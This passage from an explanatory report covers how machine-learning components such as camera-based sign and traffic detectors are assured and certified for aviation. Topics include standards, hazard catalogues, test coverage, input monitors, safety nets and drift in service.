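SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing an industry standard, ARP6983 / ED-324. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to an FAA meeting, starts with the traceability problem. In the committee's view, existing standards depend on people being able to trace source code to functional requirements, but a machine produces a low-level design with no direct link to functional needs.

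The draft adds a layer between the standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers first define the requirements and architecture of the machine-learning component, then manage the data, design the model, and validate and verify the results. They then implement the component under DO-178C and DO-254, which the draft leaves unchanged. For the braking system, the records for low sun would belong to the new layer, and the code that runs the detector would keep its ordinary links.

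Developers must also show that the installed model behaves like the trained one, and they cannot do so by checking each item separately. For example, pre-processing software and a graphics processor may each meet their own requirements but together round numbers differently from the training computer. The difference appears only when the two run together, so developers have to assess it in the integrated system or software.

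The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also treats machine-learning safety as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted error. These positions are consistent only if the requirements include the thresholds. Without the 25% limit, nobody could say whether a detector that misses 20% of signs in glare is correct.

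The first issue will cover only supervised models that do not change in service, at assurance level C or below. This scope is compatible with EASA's initial exclusion of levels A and B. It would include the braking alert but exclude the runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues studied, which they assign to level A.

Both authorities have reservations. EASA is concerned mainly about timing, because it wants the standard to support its rulemaking. The FAA's concern is that the draft concentrates on the development process and not enough on the finished model. It has described six characteristics for which it expects manufacturers to write requirements and provide evidence:

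| Characteristic | Question for the sign detector in low sun |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its outputs match the labels? |
| Behaviour | What does it do inside the ODD, and what does it do outside? |
| Expected error | How often will it miss signs in service? |
| Level of confidence | How certain is that estimate? |
| Sensitivity | How much does a slight increase in brightness change the output? |
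| Data completeness | Do the data cover all valid inputs, including those with the sun in view? |

Most of these questions concern the later links in the chain, where a reviewer can run the finished detector and measure the result. Only the question of data completeness concerns the ODD. The FAA's emphasis is reasonable, because careful labelling records cannot make up for a detector that fails in glare. But testing by condition covers only the conditions on the list, and that list comes from the early links.

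The FAA has already applied its approach, at assurance level D, to a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then recorded an agreed method of compliance in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle a new question within a particular project. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, call the project a pathfinder. It is a useful precedent for the braking alert, whose failure conditions are also minor, although the altitude network does not have to interpret camera images.

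### Assurance arguments

Engineers use a trace to record that two items are connected, and an assurance argument to explain why the connection supports a safety claim. They often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top, smaller claims support it, and evidence supports the smallest claims. Separate shapes mark assumptions, context and the strategy for dividing a claim into smaller ones.

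Smith and colleagues propose a reusable pattern for each of their four hazard contribution modes, and publish the one for outputs that are expected, accurate and hazardous. Two lines of reasoning support that pattern's main claim, which is that developers have managed this mode acceptably for a given component and hazardous state.

One approach examines each output to establish either that it is not hazardous when accurate, or that part of the system masks it once it crosses the safety threshold, assuming the system can detect the crossing. The other approach addresses the known causes of the hazard. Developers provide evidence that their training and validation data include the conditions that lead to the hazard, that the training objective penalises those conditions and that the tests cover them.

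The pattern can be applied to the case of a No Entry sign that applies only to a neighbouring taxiway. To complete the pattern, an analyst must ask whether it is harmless for the detector to report the sign correctly. The report could cause an unnecessary alert, so the developers need a safeguard, such as a check against the planned taxi route, and must justify the assumption that the system can tell the two taxiways apart.

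For hazardous outputs with errors, Smith and colleagues call for training data and tests that reflect the safety thresholds. For unexpected outputs, they also call for a thorough description of the operating environment.

An argument makes the judgements in the chain explicit, so that a reviewer can challenge them, but it does not determine how much evidence is enough. Smith and colleagues do not cover methods for gathering and assessing evidence. Developers would also have to complete the pattern separately for each hazard the component might contribute to.

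### Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are considering Overarching Properties as an alternative way to show compliance for software that existing standards do not suit. Under this method, a manufacturer does not complete a fixed list of activities. It argues that the product has three properties:

- Intent: the written description of the product's behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want.
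- Correctness: the product behaves as described under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect.

For the sign detector, Intent concerns whether missing up to 25% of signs in glare is acceptable to the people who will rely on the alert. Correctness concerns whether the detector stays within that limit. Innocuity concerns anything else the detector may have learned, such as a response to red-and-white barriers, which is the kind of unintended function that DO-178C's backward links help to find.

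Paul and colleagues apply the method to their runway alignment system. Engineers cannot always identify parts of a neural network and trace them to requirements, so Paul and colleagues argue for Innocuity indirectly. They identify the ways the component could contribute to an unacceptable effect, and show that a requirement on the component or on the system that receives its output mitigates each one. From this they conclude that no part of the network can have an unacceptable effect.

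The conclusion holds only if the list of failure conditions is complete, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is hard to prove. If nobody thinks of barriers, no requirement mitigates the model's response to them. With this method, analysts search for unintended function in the hazard assessment rather than in the weights, but the search still depends on what they can imagine.

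One of their requirements links a hazard directly to training data. The data must include modified images that exercise all known variations, other than deliberate attacks, that could affect the model's output. The requirement's record lists the hazard it mitigates, misleading correction data, and the item that must meet it, the neural network. The record also marks the requirement as derived, DO-178C's term for one with no direct link to a higher-level requirement. The safety assessment justifies the requirement instead.

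The link is clear, but the requirement is hard to verify because "all known" variations has no definite limit. A reviewer can verify a requirement for a fixed number, such as 400 images with the sun in view, by counting. Paul and colleagues present the "all known" requirement as an illustration and do not assess its quality.

The example also shows the value of checking links in both directions. The network outputs the aircraft's sideways position and its heading angle, but the listed requirements for the perception unit and its network mention only the angle. A reviewer who starts from the position output finds no requirement for it, and one who starts from the failure conditions finds a catastrophic loss of correction data that no listed requirement addresses. The list is illustrative and a real project would have many more requirements, but conventional tracing can find these gaps without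 any insight into the network's weights.

Paul and colleagues also require the team developing the component and the team qualifying it to use separate data. In the low-sun example, the developers could not tune version 14 on the 400 test images and then present the result as independent evidence.

### Status in October 2026

| Framework | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024; usable in individual projects, but not definitive guidance |
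| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | Proposal published in June 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; a three-month consultation opened in November 2025 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| Argument patterns for hazard contribution modes | Research, published in 2020 |
| Overarching Properties for neural networks | Research report of July 2026, which is not FAA policy |

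EASA's list of publications dates the proposed Issue 3 to 3 June 2026, and the agency's announcement says it is the last concept paper planned under the current AI roadmap. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) gives the length of the consultation on NPA 2025-07. The proposal's specifications are generic, and Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to the regulations for each area of aviation. Until formal rules exist, EASA allows manufacturers to use Issue 2 through a Certification Review Item, which is similar in purpose to an FAA issue paper.

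ARP6983/ED-324 has missed its target of June 2026. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from August to mid-September 2025, and the committee scheduled a second SAE ballot for March 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft and gives no reason for the delay.

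The standard's title has also changed since the consultation, from a "process standard" for developing and approving aeronautical products that implement AI to "considerations" for systems and equipment that implement machine learning. The new title matches the draft's narrower technical scope. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027, so manufacturers may have the standard for six months before they have its use cases. EASA's concern about timing also appears justified, since the standard's new date is the last day of the year in which EASA planned its second proposal.

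National authorities can also write their own conditions. UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* finds the existing certification specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine-learning systems, and draws on EASA's framework to address this. Vidot and colleagues had expected the regulation for large aircraft to need no change. For now, a manufacturer of the braking system would have to agree with its authority, project by project, which links to record and what evidence each link needs.

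## Gaps the mapping reveals

When developers trace a whole catalogue through the braking system, some entries reach a test result and others stop short. The chain also breaks in the other direction, when testers find an error that matches no entry. This table sorts the breaks by their place in the chain, with invented examples:

| Where the chain breaks | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Between an entry and the test data | The dataset has no images of worn signs | Collect images or exclude the condition |
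| Between a test result and the catalogue | The detector misses signs at one airport for no listed reason | Examine errors by group and add the missing entry |
| Between single entries and real scenes | Snow, fog and low sun occur together | Test pairs of conditions and selected larger combinations |
| Between one detector and the whole design | The same glare defeats both detectors | Add a different kind of sensor or data |
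| Between the operational design domain (ODD) and the aircraft in flight | Fog thickens beyond the permitted limit and nothing reacts | Monitor the inputs, or store the known errors |
| Between listed and unlisted causes | De-icing fluid dries on the camera window | Estimate the share of unseen causes |
| Between approval and service | The airline adds winter routes | Count errors in service |

### Entries without test data

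To audit a dataset against a catalogue, reviewers record which entries each image illustrates, then look for entries with few or no images. In work by Zendel and colleagues, experts could not judge roughly a tenth of the CV-HAZOP entries for stereo vision because of such gaps.

WildDash, a set of driving images that Zendel and other researchers published in 2018, comes with each image marked for hazards such as overexposure, blur and particles in the air. A tester can compare an algorithm's score on images with and without a given hazard. The algorithms the researchers compared are now outdated, but the marking scheme would work equally well for images of airport signs.

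An audit of the sign detector's test images might produce these results, assuming independent images:

| Catalogue entry | Test images | Missed signs | What the test supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun ahead | 400 | 80 | A miss rate below about 24% |
| Snow on half the sign | 12 | 0 | A miss rate below about 22% |
| Worn paint | 0 | None | Nothing |
| Sun reflected off a wet taxiway | Not recorded | Not recorded | Nothing |

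A detector that missed 22% of signs half-covered by snow would still pass the snow test one time in 20, even though the row for snow looks the most reassuring. The dataset may already contain hundreds of suitable images of reflected sun that nobody marked, so reviewers could close that gap by going through the existing images again. Closing the gap for worn paint requires new photographs of worn signs.

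An audit can find a gap only if the catalogue or the ODD lists the missing condition. The ODD for the original LARD images, for example, left out parallel runways. The images could therefore have covered every permitted condition without showing any, and counting the images would not have revealed the omission.

If developers cannot obtain images of worn signs, they can exclude worn signs from the ODD. The aircraft will still encounter them, so the crew or the system must recognise a worn sign as one the detector may miss.

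### Errors without a catalogue entry

Testers can also start from the detector's mistakes. Suppose it misses the sign in 1,000 of 10,000 test images, which just meets Pai's limit of 10%. The testers calculate the miss rate for each airport, time of day and type of weather. At one airport, the detector misses 200 of 400 signs, or 50%, compared with 8.3% everywhere else. They look at those 200 images and find that tall grass hides the bottom of the signs. The catalogue has no entry for vegetation, so they add one.

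The airport helped the testers find the cause but was not itself the cause. Sometimes a group contains many errors and the reason stays unclear. For example, an analyst would still have to find out whether noise, missing detail or the lights themselves caused the night-time errors that Paul and colleagues measured.

Results from small groups are hard to interpret. If the detector misses four of 20 signs in hail, the measured miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%, so the detector may be no worse in hail than elsewhere. Comparing many groups produces false leads. Testers who compare 200 groups and flag any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time should expect about ten, even if the detector performs equally well in every group.

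Grouping by recorded attributes also fails if nobody recorded the attribute that matters. If the grass had grown beside a few signs at every airport, no airport would have stood out. Testers can instead use software to sort the missed images by visual similarity, then look for what each cluster has in common. This can reveal an unexpected cause, but the software may just as easily group the images by something irrelevant to the failures, such as the colour of the sky.

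All these methods start from incorrect outputs, so they cannot find outputs that are accurate but hazardous, such as the correct detection of a closed runway.

### Combinations of conditions

Suppose developers describe scenes with 20 parameters, such as snow cover, visibility and the sun's position, and divide each into four levels. That gives 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, different scenes. At one scene per second, testing them all would take about 35,000 years.

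There are far fewer pairs of values than full combinations. Two parameters can be chosen from 20 in 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 ways. Each parameter has four values, so each choice gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 190 × 16 = 3,040. Every scene contains 190 of these pairs, so testers need many fewer than 3,040 scenes to cover them all.

They need at least 16, because a scene can contain only one of the 16 pairs for any two parameters. They never need more than 125, for the following reason:

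1. A randomly chosen scene has a 1 in 16 chance of containing any particular pair.
2. On average, it therefore contains 1/16 of the pairs that the testers have not yet covered, so at least one scene contains that many or more.
3. If the testers always choose such a scene, the number of uncovered pairs falls to 15/16 of its previous value, or less, each time.
4. After 125 scenes, at most 3,040 × (15/16)¹²⁵ = 0.95 pairs remain. The number must be whole, so none remain.

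Some pairs of conditions, such as dense fog and a clear view of the sun, cannot occur, so testers have to remove them before they choose the scenes.

If the detector always fails when two particular values occur together, a set of scenes that contains every pair is certain to expose the failure, but it may not expose one that needs three. Any three parameters have 4³ = 64 combinations of values, so 40 scenes would leave out at least 24 even if they covered every pair. A detector that copes with snow in fog, snow in low sun and fog in low sun could still miss a sign half covered by snow, in thin fog, with the sun behind it. The 20 parameters have 1,140 × 64 = 72,960 such triples, and engineers who know cameras and taxiing can pick out the plausible ones.

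The guarantee also applies only to pairs of conditions that always cause a failure. If a pair makes the detector miss half the signs, a single scene with that pair has a 50% chance of showing no miss. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate for a pair is at most 25%, testers need 11 independent images with that pair and no misses. The overall share of misses also does not estimate the probability of failure in service, because the scenes do not reflect how often conditions occur. Each level of snow cover appears about equally often in the set.

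The data requirements in *Runway Sign Classifier* allow 1,296 possible scenes, which contain only 166 pairs of values. If the weather allows, a developer could film all the pairs at the three required airports in a few days and use the remaining time to repeat the difficult ones.

### One cause that defeats two detectors

A manufacturer might install a second sign detector, with a different camera and a different model, so that the crew receive an alert if either detector confirms the sign. By the earlier glare calculation, each detector misses a sign with probability 0.00005 in ordinary conditions and 0.387 in glare. If glare affects 1% of encounters, each misses about 0.39% of signs overall.

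An engineer who treated the detectors as independent would multiply 0.0039 by itself and get 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. But the two face the same glare at the same time. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, the correct calculation is:

P(both miss) = 0.99 × 0.00005² + 0.01 × 0.387² = 0.0015

This is nearly 100 times the first answer. The second detector reduces missed signs by a factor of 2.6 rather than 255, and the pair still exceeds its limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

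Moving the cameras apart does little to help when the sun is in view. In the runway alignment system, Paul and colleagues place one camera on the nose and one on each wing. Dirt on one lens leaves the others clear. But the sun is so distant that its direction is the same from all three positions, and cameras pointing the same way will have it in the same part of the image.

Engineers can use the catalogue as a checklist for the common-cause analysis that the safety assessment already requires. For each entry, they ask whether it would affect both channels. These are plausible answers for four ways of adding a second source of information:

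| Catalogue entry | Same model, second camera | Different model, same camera | Infrared camera with its own model | Airport map and satellite position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun ahead | Affects both | Affects both | May affect both, because the sun also emits infrared | Affects one |
| Snow on half the sign | Affects both | Affects both | May affect both | Affects one |
| Dirt on one lens | Affects one | Affects both | Affects one | Affects one |
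| Wrong labels in the training images | Affects both | Affects both if they share the images | Affects one if the labels are separate | Affects one |
| A temporary sign that the map omits | Affects neither camera | Affects neither model | Affects neither camera | Affects the map only |

The map gives the best protection against the visual entries, but it has a weakness of its own. A manufacturer can claim that any of these pairs is independent only for particular entries, and has to test the doubtful cells.

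### Conditions the aircraft cannot recognise

If developers exclude visibility below 150 metres from the ODD, something must detect when visibility falls below that limit. The crew can judge fog reasonably well, but they cannot judge whether an image differs from the training data in ways that matter to the network. An out-of-distribution monitor is a program that attempts this. It scores each image, for example by how far the network's internal values lie from those for the training images, and rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

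Cima and colleagues argue that performance on new data can be guaranteed only if inputs are checked to fit the intended distribution. The guarantee rests on a bound on generalisation error, which is valid only for inputs drawn from that distribution.

A monitor of this kind detects unfamiliar images, which are not the same as images that the detector gets wrong:

| | Detector is right | Detector is wrong |
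|---|---|---|
| **Familiar image** | Normal operation | A missed sign with no warning |
| **Unfamiliar image** | An unnecessary warning | A useful warning |

Snow-covered signs belong in the top right cell if the training data contained many of them with the wrong label. The detector has then learned to ignore the signs, and the images are too familiar to trigger the monitor.

Unnecessary warnings can outnumber useful ones even if the monitor is accurate. Suppose one image in 1,000 comes from outside the ODD, and the monitor rejects 95% of those images and 1% of images from inside the ODD. Of 100,000 images, it would correctly reject 95 of the 100 from outside and wrongly reject 999 of the 99,900 from inside, so only 95 of 1,094 rejections, about 9%, would be correct. Developers can remove isolated false warnings by requiring several rejections in a row before the system tells the crew. But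 this doesn't help when unusual evening light causes the false rejections, because the light affects every image.

Monitors are hard to test because they are meant to react to conditions that developers did not foresee, but developers can test them only with conditions that somebody did foresee. If a monitor rejects every test image of smoke, that is evidence that it rejects smoke, but not that it would reject a condition nobody thought to test. Developers can make the test fairer by withholding some conditions from the people who set the threshold, and they should report the result for each condition rather than a single average.

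The evidence so far does not justify much reliance on monitors that watch a complex function and hand control to a simpler one when necessary. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reports on a 2021–2024 US research project that examined this approach, known as run-time assurance. The project concluded that engineers need better methods for managing uncertainty in learned models and recommended more research on real-time monitoring.

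### Safety nets

For a few functions, developers can find every input that a network gets wrong before the aircraft flies. They can store these inputs, with the right answers, in a table called a safety net. To recognise a dangerous input in flight, a check module then only has to look it up in the table. If the input is there, the system gives the stored answer, and otherwise it runs the network.

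*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) builds safety nets for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. Both are open-source approximations of ACAS X, the planned successor to the collision-avoidance system that airliners now carry. Their neural networks compress a large table of correct advice that other researchers had calculated in advance.

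The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide each input into fixed values. The turning system, for example, uses 32 distances to the other aircraft, 41 directions to it and 41 relative headings.
2. Train the networks on all the resulting grid points.
3. Run the networks on every grid point and compare their advice with the original table.
4. Store each disagreement, with the correct advice, in the safety net.

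The developers used the same data for training and testing. This would normally be a serious mistake, but the networks only had to memorise a finite table, so they had no new inputs to generalise to.

| | Turning system | Climb and descent system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points for each network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
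| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net's table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A MiB is about a million bytes. Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4,096 MiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need, and with the 512 MB of memory in a recent flight management computer. On a workstation's processor, the two systems took an average of 20 and 46 microseconds to produce advice, and the update cycle is one second. The study includes no test on avionics hardware.

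The size comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the larger table is for a much larger problem. The turning system has 40 × 53,792 = 2.15 million grid points, and a plain array with one byte of advice for each would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the networks and safety net together. The same array for the climb and descent system would take about 35 MiB instead of 223. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage could shrink the climb and descent system to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the array, but the turning system's networks alone are larger than its array. Compression would matter at full scale, because they estimate about 1.2 billion states for each part of the full horizontal system, and even one byte per state would exceed the computer's memory. Nobody has yet shown how large a safety net that system would need, and Christensen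 and colleagues warn against reading their figures as an estimate.

The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point, however good the networks are, because a worse network only makes the safety net larger. Christensen and colleagues point out that generalisation error on the grid therefore doesn't need to be estimated, since it is exactly zero. EASA asks for limits on generalisation error in its guidance, and the usual statistical limits are too loose for large networks.

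The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- The developers can list every input. The two systems round continuous measurements to the nearest grid point, so the guarantee does not cover what happens between points. The original tables interpolate there instead.
- The right answer for every input is already known. If the original table gives bad advice for some encounter, the safety net preserves it.
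- The aircraft stays within the grid. In the turning system, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, while the full specification allows speeds from 0 to 600 knots.

Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net that relaxed the first condition. Its developers used verification software to check whole regions of the input space, so their guarantee covered the values between grid points. But they checked only fixed speeds and a single value of the time until closest approach.

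The sign detector meets none of these conditions. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with about 24,000 digits. No table lists the correct answer for each, and the camera does not round its input to points on a grid. Safety nets solve the recognition problem only for systems that take a few numbers as input, so the braking system would still depend on tests and imperfect monitors.

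### Whether a catalogue can be complete

A catalogue is complete if every circumstance that could lead to a dangerous error is on it. Critics argue that nobody can show this:

1. To show that a list is complete, one must rule out every circumstance that is not on it.
2. One can rule out a circumstance only after thinking of it or observing it.
3. There is no complete list of circumstances to check against, because such a list would face the same question.
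4. Completeness therefore cannot be shown.

The argument applies to open environments, such as an airport in all weathers, but not to the grid in the collision-avoidance study, where developers can check every input.

A statistician might reply that safety does not require proof. It may be enough to know that unlisted causes are rare, and there is a way to estimate this. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on codebreaking during the Second World War. If N observations include n₁ kinds of event seen exactly once, the probability that the next observation is of a new kind is about:

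Unseen share ≈ n₁ ÷ N

If we set aside one of the N observations at random, its kind will be missing from the rest only if that kind occurred once. The chance of this is n₁ ÷ N. The next observation from the same source is in almost the same position, so the chance that it will be of a new kind is about n₁ ÷ N.

Suppose engineers collect 500 detector errors from independent encounters and sort them by cause into 40 kinds, 15 of which occurred only once. The estimated share of errors from causes not yet seen is 15 ÷ 500, or 3%. If the component misses two signs in 10,000 encounters and the same share applies to those misses, unknown causes account for about six misses per million encounters. The manufacturer can reserve part of the limit on misses for them.

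The estimate depends on how people define the kinds. If two of the 15 are "insect on the lens" and "mud on the lens", an analyst could merge them into "dirt on the lens", a kind that occurred twice. The estimate would then fall to 13 ÷ 500, or 2.6%, without any new data. The engineers should settle the definitions before they count.

The list can be incomplete even when the estimate is zero. A kind of error that makes up 0.5% of all errors has an 8% chance of being absent from 500 observations. The estimate measures how common unseen causes are, not how severe they are, and it leaves out errors that nobody notices.

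The estimate's most important assumption is that future observations come from the same source as past ones. Suppose the airline begins flying to northern airports, where 20% of errors have causes that never occurred on the old routes, such as de-icing fluid on the camera window, and the other 80% follow the old pattern. The true share of errors with unseen causes on the new routes is 0.8 × 3% + 20%, or about 22%. The estimate from the old routes is still 3%, and no one could tell from the data that it is wrong.

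Suppose the next 50 errors all come from the northern airports. Six of them are each the only one of its kind in the data, and none of the 15 earlier one-off kinds recurs. The estimate is 21 ÷ 550, or 3.8%, if the engineers combine all the errors, but 6 ÷ 50, or 12%, if they use only the northern ones. The problem is hard to see in the combined figure because most of the data come from the old routes.

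The reply therefore holds for operations that continue unchanged. For new conditions, the estimate is available only after the aircraft has started operating in them and making errors. Until they have enough data, developers could restrict the aircraft to conditions like those tested, much as they would exclude an untested condition from the ODD.

In a representative test, unlisted causes of failure occur at their natural frequency, so an incomplete catalogue does not by itself make the measured failure probability wrong. Developers need the catalogue because they cannot be sure the test is representative. Even an incomplete catalogue can help them look for conditions the test left out.

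### Drift after entry into service

The sign detector's failure probability can change in service, even though its parameters do not, because operating conditions can change. Engineers call this change in conditions drift. An airline may fly to snowier airports, making a listed condition more common. The camera's window may get scratched. An airport may introduce a new sign design, making "no sign" the wrong output for an image that developers once labelled that way.

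A monitor that examines one image at a time may react to the scratches but cannot detect the change of airports, because the mild and snowy airports in the earlier example produced the same five familiar images in different proportions. To detect this kind of drift, engineers have to count how often each condition occurs over many flights and compare the counts with the frequencies in the ODD.

Counting errors would be more direct, but the detector cannot report a sign it has missed. After each flight, the airline could compare the detections and the aircraft's recorded position with a map of No Entry signs. Suppose 100 aircraft each make four flights a day and pass two signs on each flight. That gives 800 encounters a day, or 24,000 in 30 days. A component that just meets its limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would miss about five signs in that time. If glare began to affect 1% of encounters, it would miss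 about 94 over the same period, and engineers would notice the change within days.

This is far more evidence than most test programmes can gather before approval. But it arrives after crews have been exposed to the higher risk, so it suits the braking alert, whose failures are minor, better than a system whose first failure could be catastrophic. Responding to the evidence also takes time. If developers retrain the model on images of glare, the old test results no longer apply to the new model.

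### The first traffic-detection system

PilotEye, a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft, may become the first safety-related product of this kind to pass certification. Daedalean developed it with the American avionics manufacturer Avidyne. Its networks analyse images from three cameras, one facing forward and one on each side (AIN, 2022). The cameras cover different directions, so if the sun dazzles one, the others do not capture the traffic in that direction.

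The expected approval date has moved several times. Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 and hoped for approval in 2023. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* gave the end of 2024 or early 2025. AIN (2025) gave the end of 2025, by which time the two authorities had completed two of four audits. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, then said that a traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected a system that warns of runway overruns to be certified first.

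As of early October 2026, neither authority is known to have publicly announced approval of PilotEye. In September, *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) included it among the products that companies are bringing to general aviation. Destinus, a Dutch manufacturer of unmanned aircraft, announced in August 2025 that it would buy Daedalean and use the technology in its own flight systems.

The terms of any approval are therefore unknown too, but the application and the company's statements indicate what they might include:

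- Daedalean is seeking assurance level C from both authorities.
- The networks are fixed after training. In AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, the company's chief executive explains that engineers test each update before installing it on the ground.
- The system adds to existing traffic-avoidance equipment and does not replace it.
- According to Soudain, a continuous safety assessment would support the traffic-detection system in service.

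Level C may seem too low for PilotEye, because EASA and Daedalean's earlier assessment of visual traffic detection included hazardous failure conditions, which usually require level B. PilotEye supplements other equipment, which might justify the lower level, but that depends on the product's own hazard assessment.

An approval would probably need conditions written for this project. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the public comment period on EASA's first AI rules closed in March 2026, and that the agency had not yet responded to the comments when it held its AI conference in Cologne.

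For fog and dirt, much of the chain from hazard to failure mode remains private. AOPA reports that PilotEye tolerates some dirt, fog and precipitation on the lens and that its performance falls as visibility worsens. This links catalogue entries to the system's performance but doesn't provide the miss rates that a safety assessment needs. Daedalean is working on adding sensors that depend less on visibility, such as infrared cameras.

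The continuous assessment will also need a way to identify aircraft that the system missed. Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio, so engineers can compare those broadcasts with the system's detections after a flight. This method does not work for gliders without transmitters, which are among the aircraft PilotEye is meant to detect.
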